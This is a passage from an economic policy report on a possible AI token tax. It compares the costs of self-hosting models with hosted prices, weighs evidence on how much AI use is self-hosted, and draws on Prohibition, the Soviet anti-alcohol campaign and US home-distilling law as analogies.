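The negative figure means that self-hosting is already cheaper with no tax at all. The other person has no machine and must count the whole $8.40:

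8.40 / 2.08 − 1 = 304%

A token tax would have to quadruple the hosted price before this person saved money by buying a computer. The rates in current proposals are far lower. Amodei suggests 3%, Weinberg suggests 10%, and Cuban's maximum of 50 cents per million tokens would add 24% to the hosted price.

| | Example machine | Corsair desktop |
|---|---|---|
| Already owns it | −77% | −54% |
| Must buy it, 10% use | 304% | about 970% |
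| Must buy it, constant use | −39% | 49% |

A modest tax mainly changes the decision for people who are already close to breaking even. With no tax, a buyer of the example machine breaks even by using it 49% of the time, or nearly 12 hours a day. A 10% tax lowers that to 44%, and a 50% tax lowers it to 30%, or about seven hours a day. Few individuals generate text for that long, but a company with a steady flow of documents might.

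The owner's advantage depends on which host the comparison uses. Against the cheapest host, at $0.449, the owner's break-even tax is 5%, so with no tax, buying tokens would be slightly cheaper than running the computer. For an owner who would otherwise sell the machine, the resale value they give up is also a cost.

These sums leave out input tokens, which hosts also charge for. This matters most for coding agents, which may read far more text than they write. On OpenRouter, most customers paid less than 15 cents per million input tokens for this model, partly because hosts discount text they have already processed. A home user pays no host for input, but processing it takes time and electricity.

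The break-even tax can change quickly with hosts' prices. When Qwen3.8 27B came out in August, OpenRouter had only one host for it, which charged $3.20 per million output tokens. At that price, the buyer's break-even tax would have been 162%. Competition among hosts nearly doubled the break-even tax in about three months, so a government could have raised its tax considerably without making self-hosting more attractive than it had been at launch.

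Prices for hosted models may not stay this low. *AI bill shock*, an article by the consulting firm Analysys Mason, notes that companies selling tokens are losing money. If they raised prices to cover their costs, the break-even tax would fall.

Knoop and Holtmann approach the same question by asking how long the hardware takes to pay for itself. They divide its price by the money it saves each day:

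*T* = *C* / (*V* × (*P*<sub>cloud</sub> − *P*<sub>self</sub>))

Here *C* is the price of the hardware, *V* is the number of tokens a day in millions, and the two *P*s are the hosted price and the running cost per million. According to the paper's abstract, the hardware pays for itself in under four months at a "moderate volume" of 30 million tokens a day. That is 347 tokens a second around the clock, a lot for a small business. Even at that volume, by the paper's calculations, a $2,000 RTX 5090 takes 292 days to pay for itself against OpenAI's cheap GPT-5 nano. At 1 million tokens a day it takes 8,772 days, or 24 years. Against Claude Opus 4.5, which cost $15 per million at the time, the card pays for itself in four days at the higher volume, but an 8-billion-weight model is not a substitute for Opus on hard tasks.

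### What each kind of machine can run

An ordinary gaming computer can run capable models in late 2026. Alibaba released Qwen 4 35B-A3B, which uses about 3 billion of its weights per token, on December 3. InsiderLLM's *Qwen 4 35B-A3B Is Here* reports that in tests the next day, it ran at 127 tokens a second on an RTX 3090, a card with 24 gigabytes of memory, and at 34 on a 12-gigabyte RTX 3060 with some of the weights in the computer's main memory.

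The next tier up is desktops whose processor and graphics share one pool of memory. The 128-gigabyte models in Voltgrid News' survey of makers' American stores cost from $3,499.99 to $7,901. Tom's Hardware's *Apple Mac Studio (M5 Ultra) review* lists a Mac Studio with 256 gigabytes of memory and 4 terabytes of storage at $12,299, and warns that owners can't add memory later. By November, buyers had to wait 13 to 15 weeks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Going deep on local AI performance benchmarking with Apple’s Mac Studio*.

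| Machine | Memory for the model | Price | Example of a model it can run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming computer | 12 to 32 GB on the graphics card | From about $1,000 with used parts | Qwen 4 35B-A3B; Qwen3.8 27B with at least 24 GB |
| Small AI desktop | 128 GB | $3,500 to $7,901 | Qwen3.8 Flash-Next, 180 billion weights |
| High-end workstation | 256 GB | About $12,300 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
| Data-centre server | More than 1,000 GB | $300,000 to $350,000 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 1.6 trillion weights |

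Almost no household can afford the hardware to run the largest open-weight models. *Reality Check* (Sukhareva, 2026) estimates that DeepSeek-V4-Pro in its original form needs about eight of Nvidia's B200 processors or four of the newer B300s. A complete DGX B300 server costs $300,000 to $350,000. *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (2025) reports that an earlier model, Kimi-K2, needed 1,000 gigabytes of memory and 16 older processors costing $240,000.

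That study estimates that the Kimi-K2 system could produce 507 million tokens a month at 800 tokens a second, which would take 176 hours, or roughly a month of office hours. Spread over three years, the hardware alone would cost about $13 per million tokens. A company can batch its employees' requests much as a host does, but its hardware would get little use after most of them go home.

Memory has become the expensive part of a home machine because data centres are buying so much of it. Digital Matters' *Local AI Hardware Prices Nearly Doubled in 2026* (2026) tracks the price of one 128-gigabyte computer, the Framework Desktop, which rose from $1,999 in February 2025 to $2,459 in January 2026 and $3,449 in October. In March, Apple began charging $2,000 instead of $1,600 to upgrade the previous Mac Studio from 96 to 256 gigabytes, which raised the price per extra gigabyte from $10 to $12.50.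 "Nearly doubled" overstates these increases, since the Framework's total rise was 73% and began before 2026. Higher memory prices raise the break-even tax for anyone who still has to buy a machine, but not for the gamer who already has one.

### How far local models trail the best

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimates that the best models that run on a single top gaming graphics card match the leading models overall from 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch says the real gap may be somewhat longer, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular tests. Its *Open-weight models* shows that this estimate, from August 2025, is its latest for consumer hardware.

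Epoch AI found that open-weight models of any size lagged the frontier by an average of four months between January and May 2026. A company that can afford a large server can therefore get closer to the frontier than a person with a gaming card.

Open-weight models that run on a laptop have improved quickly, even though the top MacBook Pro had the same 128 gigabytes of memory in May 2026 as in May 2024. According to *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), the best open-weight model it could run scored 10 in 2024 and 47 in 2026 on an intelligence index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The article calls this a doubling every 10.7 months, which is misleading because a model that scores 40 is not twice as intelligent as one that scores 20.

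Newer tests give some support to Epoch's warning. OpenRouter lists a score of 79.8% for Qwen3.8 27B on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work at a computer's command line, and 5.6% on Terminal-Bench 4.0. The drop shows how much a small model's apparent standing can depend on the choice of test. It doesn't prove that Alibaba tuned the model for the older version, since the newer one is presumably harder for every model.

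The break-even tax doesn't account for this lag, or for how many tasks a weaker model can handle. Someone who needs the best closed model can't run it at home at any tax rate, though a high tax might persuade them to settle for a weaker one.

### Setup time, upkeep and privacy

Installing a model can take minutes, but getting it to run well can take much longer. Qwen 4 35B-A3B includes a lookup table that increases the download from about 24 gigabytes to 35. InsiderLLM's tester found that keeping the table in the computer's main memory worked well, while forcing it onto the graphics card made a smaller version of the model about 60 times slower, at 2.25 tokens a second. Four of the 12 predictions the tester had written down beforehand were wrong, and a beginner would presumably do worse.

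The formula should include the owner's time as well as the hardware. Suppose setup and upkeep take ten hours over three years, and the owner values each hour at $30. For the gamer who uses the machine 10% of the time, this $300 adds $0.79 per million tokens, bringing the total to $1.26, still below the hosted price. At 1% use, it adds $7.93, and the gamer's break-even tax rises from −77% to 304%, the same as for the person who had to buy the machine.

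Light users save little by running a model at home. At 1% use, the gamer would produce 12.6 million tokens a year, which a host would sell for about $26. Producing them at home costs $6 in electricity, so the gamer would save about $20 a year, before counting the time spent. A 10% tax would add less than $3 to that saving. Few people would learn to run a model for that amount unless they enjoy it.

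For businesses, Analysys Mason lists upkeep, quickly ageing hardware and slower answers as drawbacks. An employee who has to wait for a slow model may get less done, and the lost work can easily cost the company more than it saves on tokens. In return, the company knows roughly what it will spend. Agents can run up large and unpredictable bills with a hosted provider, whereas a server the company owns can produce only so many tokens, which also limits how much useful work it can do.

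Some users value privacy enough to ignore the price. *AI Got Expensive. Now What?* (2026), by a Mozilla.ai employee who works on a tool for running models locally, says local AI used to appeal mainly to defence contractors, "paranoid" developers and people with health data. The article argues that cost became the main reason to run models locally in 2026, when GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, sharply raised what subscribers paid to use the strongest models. Meanwhile, many prices per token were flat or falling.

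Buyers who value privacy will pay more to self-host. If a clinic would pay an extra $5 per million tokens to keep patients' records on its own machines, a self-hosting cost of $8.40 is effectively $3.40, and the break-even tax falls from 304% to 63%. If the clinic would pay an extra $7, it would self-host even without a tax.

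## How much AI use is self-hosted today?

The public evidence is too weak to show, even roughly, what percentage of AI use is self-hosted. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) calls complete measurement of open models "nearly impossible" because people may run them locally.

Researchers tend to assume that most AI use is hosted. Saad-Falcon and colleagues write that large data centres handle most queries, and Lee, Li and Widder (2026), in *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center*, write that language models reach people mainly through cloud services. They are very likely right if use is counted by number of people, since the popular chatbots are hosted, but both teams make the claim in passing, without measuring it. Lee and colleagues cite work by Nagle on competition among cloud companies, which cannot show how much use happens outside the cloud.

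### Tokens on OpenRouter

Nagle and Yue collected OpenRouter's daily figures for each model from May to September 2025. They multiplied tokens by prices to estimate revenue and used public test scores to compare quality.

Closed models accounted for about 79% of the tokens and 96% of the revenue, even though open models cost about a sixth as much. The quality gap was fairly small. On GPQA, a test of PhD-level science questions, the open models' average score was about 90% of the closed models'. The time open models took to match the best closed score on GPQA fell from 27 weeks in early 2024 to 13 weeks in early 2025.

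Many customers chose a closed model even when an open one was cheaper and scored better on the tests. Nagle and Yue estimate that switching in those cases would have saved $24.8 billion across the whole market in 2025, though they extrapolate from a service with just under 1% of that market. They suggest customers may have found switching costly, trusted familiar brands or avoided foreign models, but they could not tell which reason mattered most. Some customers may also have been paying for qualities the tests don't measure.

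If such a large discount didn't attract most customers, a 10% tax on closed models would hardly have moved many more to open ones. But a year later the pattern on OpenRouter had reversed. *The Term "Local LLM" Bundles Two Markets into One*, a blog post by someone who runs a model at home, reports that Chinese open-weight models processed 40.48 trillion tokens there in the week of August 17 to 23, 2026, while American models processed 9.66 trillion.

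The discount had barely changed. The post gives median prices per million tokens of $0.53 for open-weight models and $3.00 for closed ones, still a ratio of about one to six. Price alone therefore can't explain the reversal, and a likelier reason is that open-weight models had become good enough to run agents, which use far more tokens than chats. The loyalty that Nagle and Yue found in 2025 doesn't reliably predict what customers will do once a cheaper model can handle their work.

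Spending shifted toward Chinese models less than token use did. At those median prices, the Chinese models' tokens would have cost about $21 million that week and the American models' about $29 million. The estimate is crude because customers don't pay the median price and some American models are open-weight. It still suggests that a percentage tax on American providers would have lost less of its base than the token counts imply.

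OpenRouter's customers are also probably keener on open models than other buyers, because they chose a service that makes it easy to try many models. Nagle and Yue's data leave out chatbot subscriptions and companies that buy directly from a closed provider.

OpenRouter counts only hosted use. Open-weight models' share of that use could rise while self-hosting falls, because cheap hosting gives people who want to save money less reason to buy hardware.

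### Downloads and installations

Download counts can overstate or understate self-hosting. Anyone who self-hosts needs a copy of the weights, and most open-weight models are on Hugging Face, a website that publishes a download count for each one. A company that starts fresh servers every morning may download the same model every day, and so may automated software tests. Paid hosts download models too. But a company can also download a model once and copy it to a thousand laptops. Ollama, a popular program for running models at home, has its own catalogue, and Hugging Face's counts don't include downloads from it.

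Chinese models had 2.7 billion downloads, or 44.2% of the total for popular new models, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of Hugging Face data cited in The Decoder's *China wins the open model race*. That total works out at about 6.1 billion, or three downloads for every four people alive, so most downloads clearly don't represent a new user.

The Chinese share also depends heavily on which models the researchers include. The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open weight AI development* describes a Stanford analysis of all downloads between August 2024 and August 2025, in which Chinese developers accounted for only 17.1%. Both figures compare countries and don't show how many people ran a model after downloading it.

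The number of Ollama or LM Studio installations would be closer to a count of home users, but it would include everyone who tried one of these rival programs once and never used it again. Ollama can also send requests to models in the cloud, and its maker sells subscriptions for this, so a person could use Ollama every day without running a model locally.

Both programs rely on llama.cpp, a free runtime that the programmer Georgi Gerganov started in 2023 to let people run Meta's LLaMA models on ordinary computers. Lee and colleagues looked at which versions people download. Among files labelled by hardware type, 24.3% of downloads were for Nvidia's graphics software, 8.7% for Apple machines and 6.3% for Huawei chips. These figures give some idea of the hardware people use, but Lee and colleagues call them an imperfect measure of demand. They count the same person again for each update installed,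 and may miss people who get llama.cpp as part of LM Studio.

### Servers that anyone can reach

Security researchers scan the internet for computers that respond the way Ollama does. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* explains that Ollama normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on. A scan therefore finds only installations that their owners have opened to the internet, sometimes by accident.

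SentinelLABS and the scanning company Censys found 175,108 of these computers over 293 days. More than a third appeared only once, and about 23,000 formed a lasting core. Counts for a single moment are much lower. Censys' *Ollama Drama* found 21,100 in one day in September 2025. A year later, *OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) cited a count of nearly 20,000 from Shodan, a search engine for connected devices.

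Other counts are higher. ThaiCERT's *Critical Vulnerability in Ollama May Expose Over 300,000 Publicly Accessible Instances* (2026) takes the number in its title from the security company Cyera. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (2025) reports 320,102 services, but that count covers 15 different programs.

Counts taken over many months can include the same machine several times, because home internet addresses often change. They can also include decoys. Elzer and colleagues set up four that imitated Ollama with no model behind them, to see who would attack them, and a scanner could easily have counted them as real servers.

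These scans can't tell us the total number of Ollama installations because nobody knows what fraction of owners open theirs to the internet. 20,000 visible computers would mean 200,000 installations if the fraction were one in ten, or 20 million if it were one in a thousand. The similar one-day counts in 2025 and 2026 don't show that self-hosting has stopped growing, since they come from different scanners and owners may have become more careful about exposing their installations.

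Many of the visible computers are rented. Censys found large numbers at cloud companies such as Amazon and Hetzner, whose customers are self-hosting but not running local inference. SentinelLABS found 32% of the computers it counted at the largest cloud companies and another 32% on telecom and home networks. But when it sorted the same computers by type of network operator, 56% were on telecom networks, which include home internet providers, so even the split between homes and data centres is uncertain.

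### Surveys

Large surveys tend not to ask people where their AI models run. In 2026, the programmers' website Stack Overflow asked developers which kinds of AI tools they used at work, such as coding assistants or chat tools, but either kind can use a hosted model or a local one. Our World in Data also warns that the respondents aren't a random sample, because frequent visitors to Stack Overflow are more likely to see the survey. Developers probably self-host more than other people, so even a perfect survey of developers would overstate the share among the public.

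Surveys of companies are also hard to interpret because "use" can mean different things. If a survey asks whether a company uses open-weight models, a bank that runs one on its own servers for every loan application would answer yes. So would a bank that buys all its tokens from a paid host, and perhaps one where a single engineer tried a model on a laptop.

### The House investigation

The most detailed recent evidence about companies is a joint report on Chinese AI models, published in November 2026 by the US House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. The committees concluded that American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely, but that much of this use is "hard to track". Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) explains that this is because a company can download the weights without any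 business relationship with the developer.

The committees spent seven months on the investigation. They requested documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the AI coding tool Cursor, and reviewed the companies' written answers and internal test records. They also received classified briefings and held closed meetings with federal agencies, industry representatives and academics.

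For the whole economy, the committees cite Chinese models' 41% share of downloads on the leading website for open models over the previous year. This figure has all the problems of other download counts, and it doesn't show how many of the downloads were by American users.

The evidence from the three companies is more informative:

- Airbnb runs its own versions of Alibaba's Qwen models for customer support. One assistant handles about 80,000 conversations with guests and hosts a day, and another model summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls.
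- Anysphere built Composer 2, Cursor's main in-house model, on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The public learned this only after an outside developer recognised it.
- DoorDash told the committees that it had put 25 families of Chinese models to "non-trivial" use, which it defined as at least $5,000 in computing and serving costs.

These cases show that large companies depend on open-weight models for everyday work and that outsiders may not notice, but not how common this is. The committees chose the three companies and call them "illustrative, not exhaustive". DoorDash's answer implies total costs of at least $125,000, which could be most of its AI spending or a tiny part of it. The committees also looked only at Chinese models, so their findings leave out companies that run American or European ones. The chairmen were arguing for new restrictions on Chinese models, so they had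 a reason to stress how far the models had spread.

AI use that is "hard to track" can still involve a seller. Airbnb's models run on an American service provider's machines, so that provider has at least a basic record of the use. Anysphere sells access to Composer 2 through Cursor, so a token tax could apply to it. Congress finds it hard to trace which model a product contains, but a tax office could tax Anysphere's sales without knowing where the model came from.

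### Counting users and counting tokens

The share of people who self-host could be very different from the share of tokens they produce. The blogger whose post includes the OpenRouter figures runs Qwen3.8 27B at home on two RTX 5090 cards. The machine reads about 224 million tokens a day and writes 2.25 million, mostly for agents. About 182 million of the tokens it reads are text it has already processed and can reuse.

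If 1,000 people each used 20,000 tokens a day from a hosted chatbot and another person ran a server like this, self-hosting would account for 0.1% of users and 92% of tokens. If ten more customers ran agents on hosted models, each using 835 million tokens a month, which the post describes as a heavy workload, the self-hosted share of tokens would fall to 43%. The share of users would stay at about 0.1%.

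About 26,000 servers like this one would process as many tokens as all the Chinese open-weight models on OpenRouter did in that August week, assuming OpenRouter also counts reused text. There may be far fewer such servers, since most people who try a model at home have cheaper hardware and less for it to do. SentinelLABS found that computers on home and telecom networks stored more models on average than others but were less likely to be running one, which is consistent with hobbyists collecting models and using them occasionally.

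The self-hoster with two RTX 5090s also buys hosted inference. Their server sends difficult tasks to a larger open-weight model in the cloud. A survey that sorted people into self-hosters and customers would have to count this person as both.

Companies make the difference between users and tokens even larger. Airbnb would count as one respondent in a survey of businesses, but its assistant has 80,000 conversations a day with guests who may not know they are using an open-weight model and, if asked, would probably call it Airbnb's chatbot.

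### What would give a figure

A self-hosted share of 1% of tokens would fit all of this evidence, and so would 15%. To narrow that down, researchers would need to measure hosted and self-hosted use among the same people and companies:

self-hosted share = *L* / (*L* + *H*)

Here *L* is the number of tokens they produce by self-hosting and *H* is the number they buy. Researchers could recruit a random sample of people willing to install a counter, as television companies do to measure audiences. The counter would record how many tokens each program processed and whether the model was local, but not the text.

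A sample of 10,000 people would be enough to estimate the share who self-host. If 2% of the sample did, the true share would probably be between 1.7% and 2.3%. The share of tokens would be much less certain, because a few machines like the one with two RTX 5090s could change the result. Researchers would need to include more heavy users than a random sample would, then correct the estimate for the difference.

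Companies need a separate count that distinguishes owned machines from rented ones. DoorDash's answer to Congress suggests that a large company can work out what it spends on running each model. Researchers should also value self-hosted tokens at the price a hosting company would have charged, because the revenue a percentage tax loses depends on that price.

Even a well-run study would probably underestimate how much individuals self-host. Some people do it to keep their AI use private, and they would be the least likely to install software that measures it.

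## What happened to homemade alcohol when legal drink was taxed or banned?

When the United States banned alcohol sales in 1920, and when the Soviet Union cut them in 1985, drinkers replaced some, but not all, of the legal alcohol they had lost. The untaxed supply kept growing for years in both countries. Researchers have been trying to measure untaxed drinking for much longer than self-hosted AI, and their estimates are still rough.

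### How much alcohol goes untaxed?

The World Health Organization (WHO) calls alcohol "unrecorded" if it escapes both tax and official sales figures. This includes homemade drink, smuggled bottles, alcohol bought across a border, and industrial or medical alcohol that people drink (*Traditional grain alcohol (bai jiu, 白酒) production and use*). WHO's latest estimate, from its *Global status report on alcohol and health* (2024), is that 21% of the alcohol people drink worldwide is unrecorded, as quoted in Drug Policy Facts' *Prevalence and Per Capita Consumption of Alcohol Use Worldwide*.

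Older estimates are higher. *Illicit Alcohol*, a review of methanol poisoning, gives 28.6% for 2005, and *The global proportion and volume of unrecorded alcohol in 2015* gives 25%. Part of the decline may come from changes in method. The share can also fall because people drink more legal alcohol. This happened in China, where the share fell from 29% to 25% between 2003–2005 and 2008–2010 while unrecorded drinking stayed at 1.7 litres of pure alcohol per person.

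For most countries, these numbers depend heavily on expert opinion. According to *Assessing Sustainable Development Goal Target Indicator 3.5.2*, WHO reached its 2018 estimates by combining household surveys, a questionnaire to experts and two rounds of expert panels in a statistical model. The 2015 study had survey data from only 16 countries, with 66,188 participants, and asked 129 experts about 42 countries.

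That study put unrecorded drinking at 1.6 litres of pure alcohol per person worldwide and at 2.1 litres in Europe, the highest of any region. WHO also finds that people in richer countries drink more in total, but a smaller share of it is unrecorded. Europe can still have the most unrecorded litres per person because Europeans drink so much overall.

The 21% combines homemade drink with smuggled and diverted alcohol, so it doesn't show how much people make themselves. The 2015 study asked its experts where unrecorded alcohol came from, but their impressions are a weak basis for dividing up the total. "Homemade" also includes liquor that villagers distil and sell to their neighbours. Alcohol that people make for their own use must therefore be well under 21% of world drinking, though nobody can say by how much.

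### US Prohibition

Prohibition, from 1920 to 1933, banned making, selling and transporting alcoholic drinks, but not drinking them. The law also let households make cider and fruit juice for their own use, and many people left the juice to ferment.

There were no tax records of alcohol sales during Prohibition, so Miron and Zwiebel (1991), in *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition*, estimated drinking from statistics on alcohol-related deaths, mental illness and crime. They found that drinking fell at first to about 30% of its pre-Prohibition level, then rose to between 60% and 70% over the next several years. It stayed there just after the ban ended and took about another decade to recover fully.

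Home production was only part of the recovery in drinking. *From Prohibition to Regulation* describes bootleggers, rum runners and speakeasies as well as "bathtub gin". Miron and Zwiebel estimated total alcohol consumption, and their method can't separate home-made alcohol from smuggled alcohol.

Miron's later work found a smaller effect. Dills and Miron (2003), in *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis*, compared death rates from cirrhosis, a liver disease often caused by heavy drinking, across states and concluded that national Prohibition reduced cirrhosis by about 10% to 20%. Cirrhosis had already been falling before 1920, so a simple before-and-after comparison overstates Prohibition's effect. Miron (1999), in *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption*, allows that the ban may have increased drinking slightly. One possible explanation he gives is that black-market sellers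 could avoid the law cheaply, so prices did not rise much.

Cirrhosis rates are a poor measure of drinking in the first years of the ban, because the disease takes years to develop and mostly affects heavy drinkers. Drinking could have fallen sharply at first even if cirrhosis fell only modestly in the long run. The general pattern of a fall followed by a partial recovery is more certain than the exact figure of 30%.

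### The Soviet anti-alcohol campaign

The Soviet government had more control over alcohol than the American one, because it was the only legal producer and seller. It began cutting production in May 1985, shortly after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power. *The Gorbachev Anti-Alcohol Campaign and Russia's Mortality Crisis* (Bhattacharya, Gathmann and Miller, 2012) reports that the government also banned shops from selling vodka or wine before 2 p.m. on working days, raised the drinking age from 18 to 21, and raised the price of spirits by about 25% in 1985 and again in 1986. Anyone who distilled at home, or just owned the equipment, risked a large fine or prison.

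Treml's *Soviet and Russian Statistics on Alcohol Consumption and Abuse* (1997) reports that state alcohol sales per person fell by 67% in three years under Gorbachev's anti-alcohol campaign. Russians responded by making more samogon, the traditional home-distilled spirit, often from sugar. The Los Angeles Times' *Anti-Alcohol Drive Targets Home-Brew Rebellion* reported in 1987 that sugar sales were rising so fast that Gorbachev called it "a scandal". Some places began rationing sugar, and police used dogs to find illegal stills. Other drinkers turned to worse substitutes, and sales of alcohol-based glue rose from 760 to 1,000 tons between 1985 and 1987.

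Researchers could at first estimate the amount of samogon (home-distilled liquor) from how much more sugar people bought than they were likely to eat, but sugar rationing made that method useless from 1986. Nemtsov (2000), in *Estimates of total alcohol consumption in Russia, 1980-1994*, used autopsies instead. Soviet forensic offices tested the blood of people who died in accidents or by violence, and the proportion with alcohol in their blood rises and falls with how much the population drinks. Nemtsov used that proportion to estimate total consumption, then subtracted state sales to estimate samogon.

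By Nemtsov's method, the average Russian drank 10.5 litres of pure alcohol from state shops and 4.2 litres of unregistered alcohol in 1984. Total drinking fell from 14.7 litres that year to 10.8 in 1986. Bhattacharya and colleagues extended the method to 77 regions and found that total drinking averaged 11.5 litres during the campaign, about a fifth less than before.

Home distilling outlasted the campaign. The government gave up in 1988 because the policy was unpopular and had cost it too much revenue. State production began to recover, but samogon production did not fall correspondingly. Treml attributes this to the price of state alcohol, which remained high enough compared with other goods that distilling still paid. People had also had three years to get stills and learn to use them.

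Nemtsov estimates that by 1993 Russians were drinking 5 litres of registered alcohol and 8.6 litres of unregistered alcohol per person. Not all of the unregistered alcohol came from home stills. The Soviet Union had collapsed, kiosks were selling cheap imported spirits, and from 1992 the official sales figures left out private shops.

Death rates are the strongest evidence that samogon did not fully replace the lost legal alcohol. Bhattacharya and colleagues expected the campaign to have the most effect where people had drunk most, so they compared changes in death rates between heavier-drinking and lighter-drinking regions. They estimate that annual deaths were 24% lower during the campaign, or about 1.61 million fewer deaths over four years. When the restrictions faded, deaths rose most in the regions where they had fallen most.

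The 24% is a model's estimate. In the raw figures, the average death rate in the campaign years was 10.4 per 1,000, about the same as the average for the earlier years in the data. But those earlier years go back to 1970, and death rates had been rising since then, so the model compares the campaign years with a higher death rate than that earlier average.

Treml doubted earlier claims of this kind. Women accounted for 54% of an official drop in deaths from heart disease, though men drank about four times as much. Police and doctors also had reasons to hide the role of alcohol in accidents and poisonings. However, Bhattacharya and colleagues relied mainly on total deaths, which relabelling doesn't change. They also found a similar fall and rise in the Baltic states, Ukraine and Belarus, which had the campaign, but not in Poland or Hungary, which did not. *The changing relation between alcohol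 and life expectancy in Russia in 1965–2017* also attributes the 1985 fall in alcohol-related deaths directly to the campaign. The number of lives saved is uncertain, but so many signs of harm are unlikely to have improved together if people had simply switched to samogon.

### Finland and Estonia

People can also avoid a country's alcohol taxes by shopping across the border. In 2004, Estonia was about to join the European Union, which would let Finns bring home large amounts of much cheaper Estonian alcohol for their own use. Finland cut its alcohol taxes by about a third to discourage these trips, and total drinking rose by roughly 10% that year.

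Untaxed drinking rose too. The increase came from travellers, who could fill a car with beer and spirits in Tallinn and take the ferry home. Home production can't explain it, because cheaper legal drink gives people less reason to make their own.

Estonia later had the same trouble with Latvia. Estonia raised its beer tax steeply in 2017, and Estonians drove south to stock up. In 2019 Estonia cut its taxes on beer and spirits by a quarter, and Latvia then cut its own tax on spirits to keep the customers.

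Cross-border buying depends on the difference between two countries' taxes and on the cost of the trip, so the two governments can reduce it by agreeing on similar rates. That would not reduce home brewing, which depends on the price of legal drink and the effort of making one's own.

### Does home production cancel the policy?

A simple way to compare the cases is to ask how much of the lost legal drinking untaxed alcohol replaced:

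share replaced = rise in untaxed drinking / fall in legal drinking

| Case | Fall in legal drinking | Rise in untaxed drinking | Share replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, start of Prohibition | Nearly all | About 30% of earlier drinking | About 30% |
| United States, later in Prohibition | Nearly all | 60% to 70% of earlier drinking | 60% to 70% |
| Russia, average for 1985–1989 compared with before | 4.7 litres per person | 1.6 litres per person | 34% |
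| Russia, 1993 compared with 1984 | 5.5 litres per person | 4.4 litres per person | 80% |

The American rows are based on the assumption that people drank little untaxed alcohol before 1920. The 34% is calculated from the regional averages of Bhattacharya and colleagues, whose figure for earlier state sales includes 1970, when sales were lower. Starting from Nemtsov's 1984 figures gives 38%.

Untaxed alcohol replaced about a third of the lost drinking at first, and well over half some years later. The table counts smuggled, stolen and commercially produced alcohol as well as homemade, so home production alone replaced less, and it did not cancel out the effect of either policy in the early years. The policies were less effective later, but the 80% figure partly reflects the collapse of a state.

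The share of legal alcohol replaced by samogon matters for health, because a litre of samogon is at least as harmful as a litre of vodka. It matters less for revenue, because the treasury loses the same tax whether a drinker gives up vodka or switches to samogon. Alcohol had supplied 12% to 14% of Soviet state revenue, so the campaign would have cost the government a great deal even if nobody had made samogon.

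Home production is too small to matter in some places but not in others. Russians were already drinking 4.2 litres of unregistered alcohol per person before the campaign began, and within two years people were buying so much sugar that officials had to ration it. In the United States, the American Homebrewers Association estimated that hobbyists made only about 1% of the country's beer in 2017, although home brewing is legal and equipment is easy to buy.

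A WHO brief goes further and finds no sign in recent evidence that people switch to unrecorded alcohol when controls tighten. That seems too strong as a general rule, given what happened in Russia. But a ban or a two-thirds cut in supply is far harsher than an ordinary tax increase, and most recent controls have been milder. The American and Soviet figures are therefore a poor guide to the effects of a 3% or 10% token tax, and would be more relevant to a ban or a very high tax.

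### How the law treats people who make their own

American law treats home brewers and home distillers differently. Congress legalised home-brewed beer in 1978. An adult can make up to 100 gallons a year without paying tax, or 200 gallons in a household with two or more adults, as long as none of it is for sale. Home winemakers have a similar exemption, but distilling spirits at home is a felony punishable by up to five years in prison.

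The size of the tax may help explain the difference. The full federal tax on beer is $18 a barrel, or about 5 cents a can, while the tax on a standard bottle of vodka is about $2.14. Spirits are also easier to hide and transport because they hold much more alcohol in the same space.

Bloomberg Law's *Home distilling ban may meet end as courts rethink federal power* traces the 1868 ban on home distilling to the years after the Civil War, when the government had raised whiskey taxes and distillers were evading them on a large scale. The ban covers homes and any connected shed or yard. Officials can't easily monitor millions of homes the way they can inspect a licensed distillery.

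Two federal appeals courts disagreed in April 2026 about whether the Constitution allows the federal ban on home distilling. Congress has the power to collect taxes and to make laws that are "necessary and proper" for doing so. Daily Intake's *5th circuit affirms ruling that home distillation ban is unconstitutional* (2026) reports that the Fifth Circuit held on April 10 that the ban goes beyond both powers. The court called the ban an "anti-revenue provision". The ban stops people from making whiskey that the government could tax. The Buckeye Institute (2026), which opposes the ban, welcomed the court's warning that the reasoning used to defend it would let Congress outlaw almost any activity in the home.

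Eleven days later, the Sixth Circuit upheld the ban as a necessary and proper way to collect the tax on alcohol, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tax Code's Home Distilling Ban Is Lawful, Appeals Court Says* (2026). On this view, keeping stills out of homes protects liquor tax revenue, because people who distil in secret don't pay the tax. Courthouse News reports that a lawyer for the hobbyists argued that Congress had passed the ban to win the temperance movement's support for a lower liquor tax.

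The Supreme Court agreed on October 19 to resolve the disagreement, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court to decide legality of federal ban on distilling liquor at home* (2026). The U.S. Department of Justice's *McNutt cert petition* (2026), the government's request for review, is limited to whether the ban is necessary and proper for collecting taxes. A ruling against the government would make it harder for Congress to forbid something at home merely to protect a tax on sales, but it would not necessarily stop Congress from taxing what people make there.

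### Wheat, cannabis and production for one's own use

Congress also has power over home production under the Commerce Clause, which lets it regulate trade between the states. Somin (2026) points out in *Fifth Circuit Strikes Down Federal Law Banning Home Alcohol Distilleries* that the Fifth Circuit didn't consider this power, so the ruling may matter less than it first appears.

The leading case is *Wickard v. Filburn* (1942). The government was limiting how much wheat farmers could grow in order to raise prices. Roscoe Filburn, an Ohio farmer, was allowed to plant 11.1 acres and planted 23. He argued that Congress had no power over wheat he used on his own farm. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, reasoning that a farmer who grows his own wheat doesn't buy any, and that many such farms together affect the national market even if one alone does not.

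In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), the Court applied the same reasoning to cannabis. Angel Raich and Diane Monson used cannabis medically, as California allowed. Monson grew her own, and federal agents destroyed her six plants. The Court ruled 6–3 that Congress could ban home-grown cannabis even when nobody sold it or took it out of the state, because exempting it would weaken the national ban.

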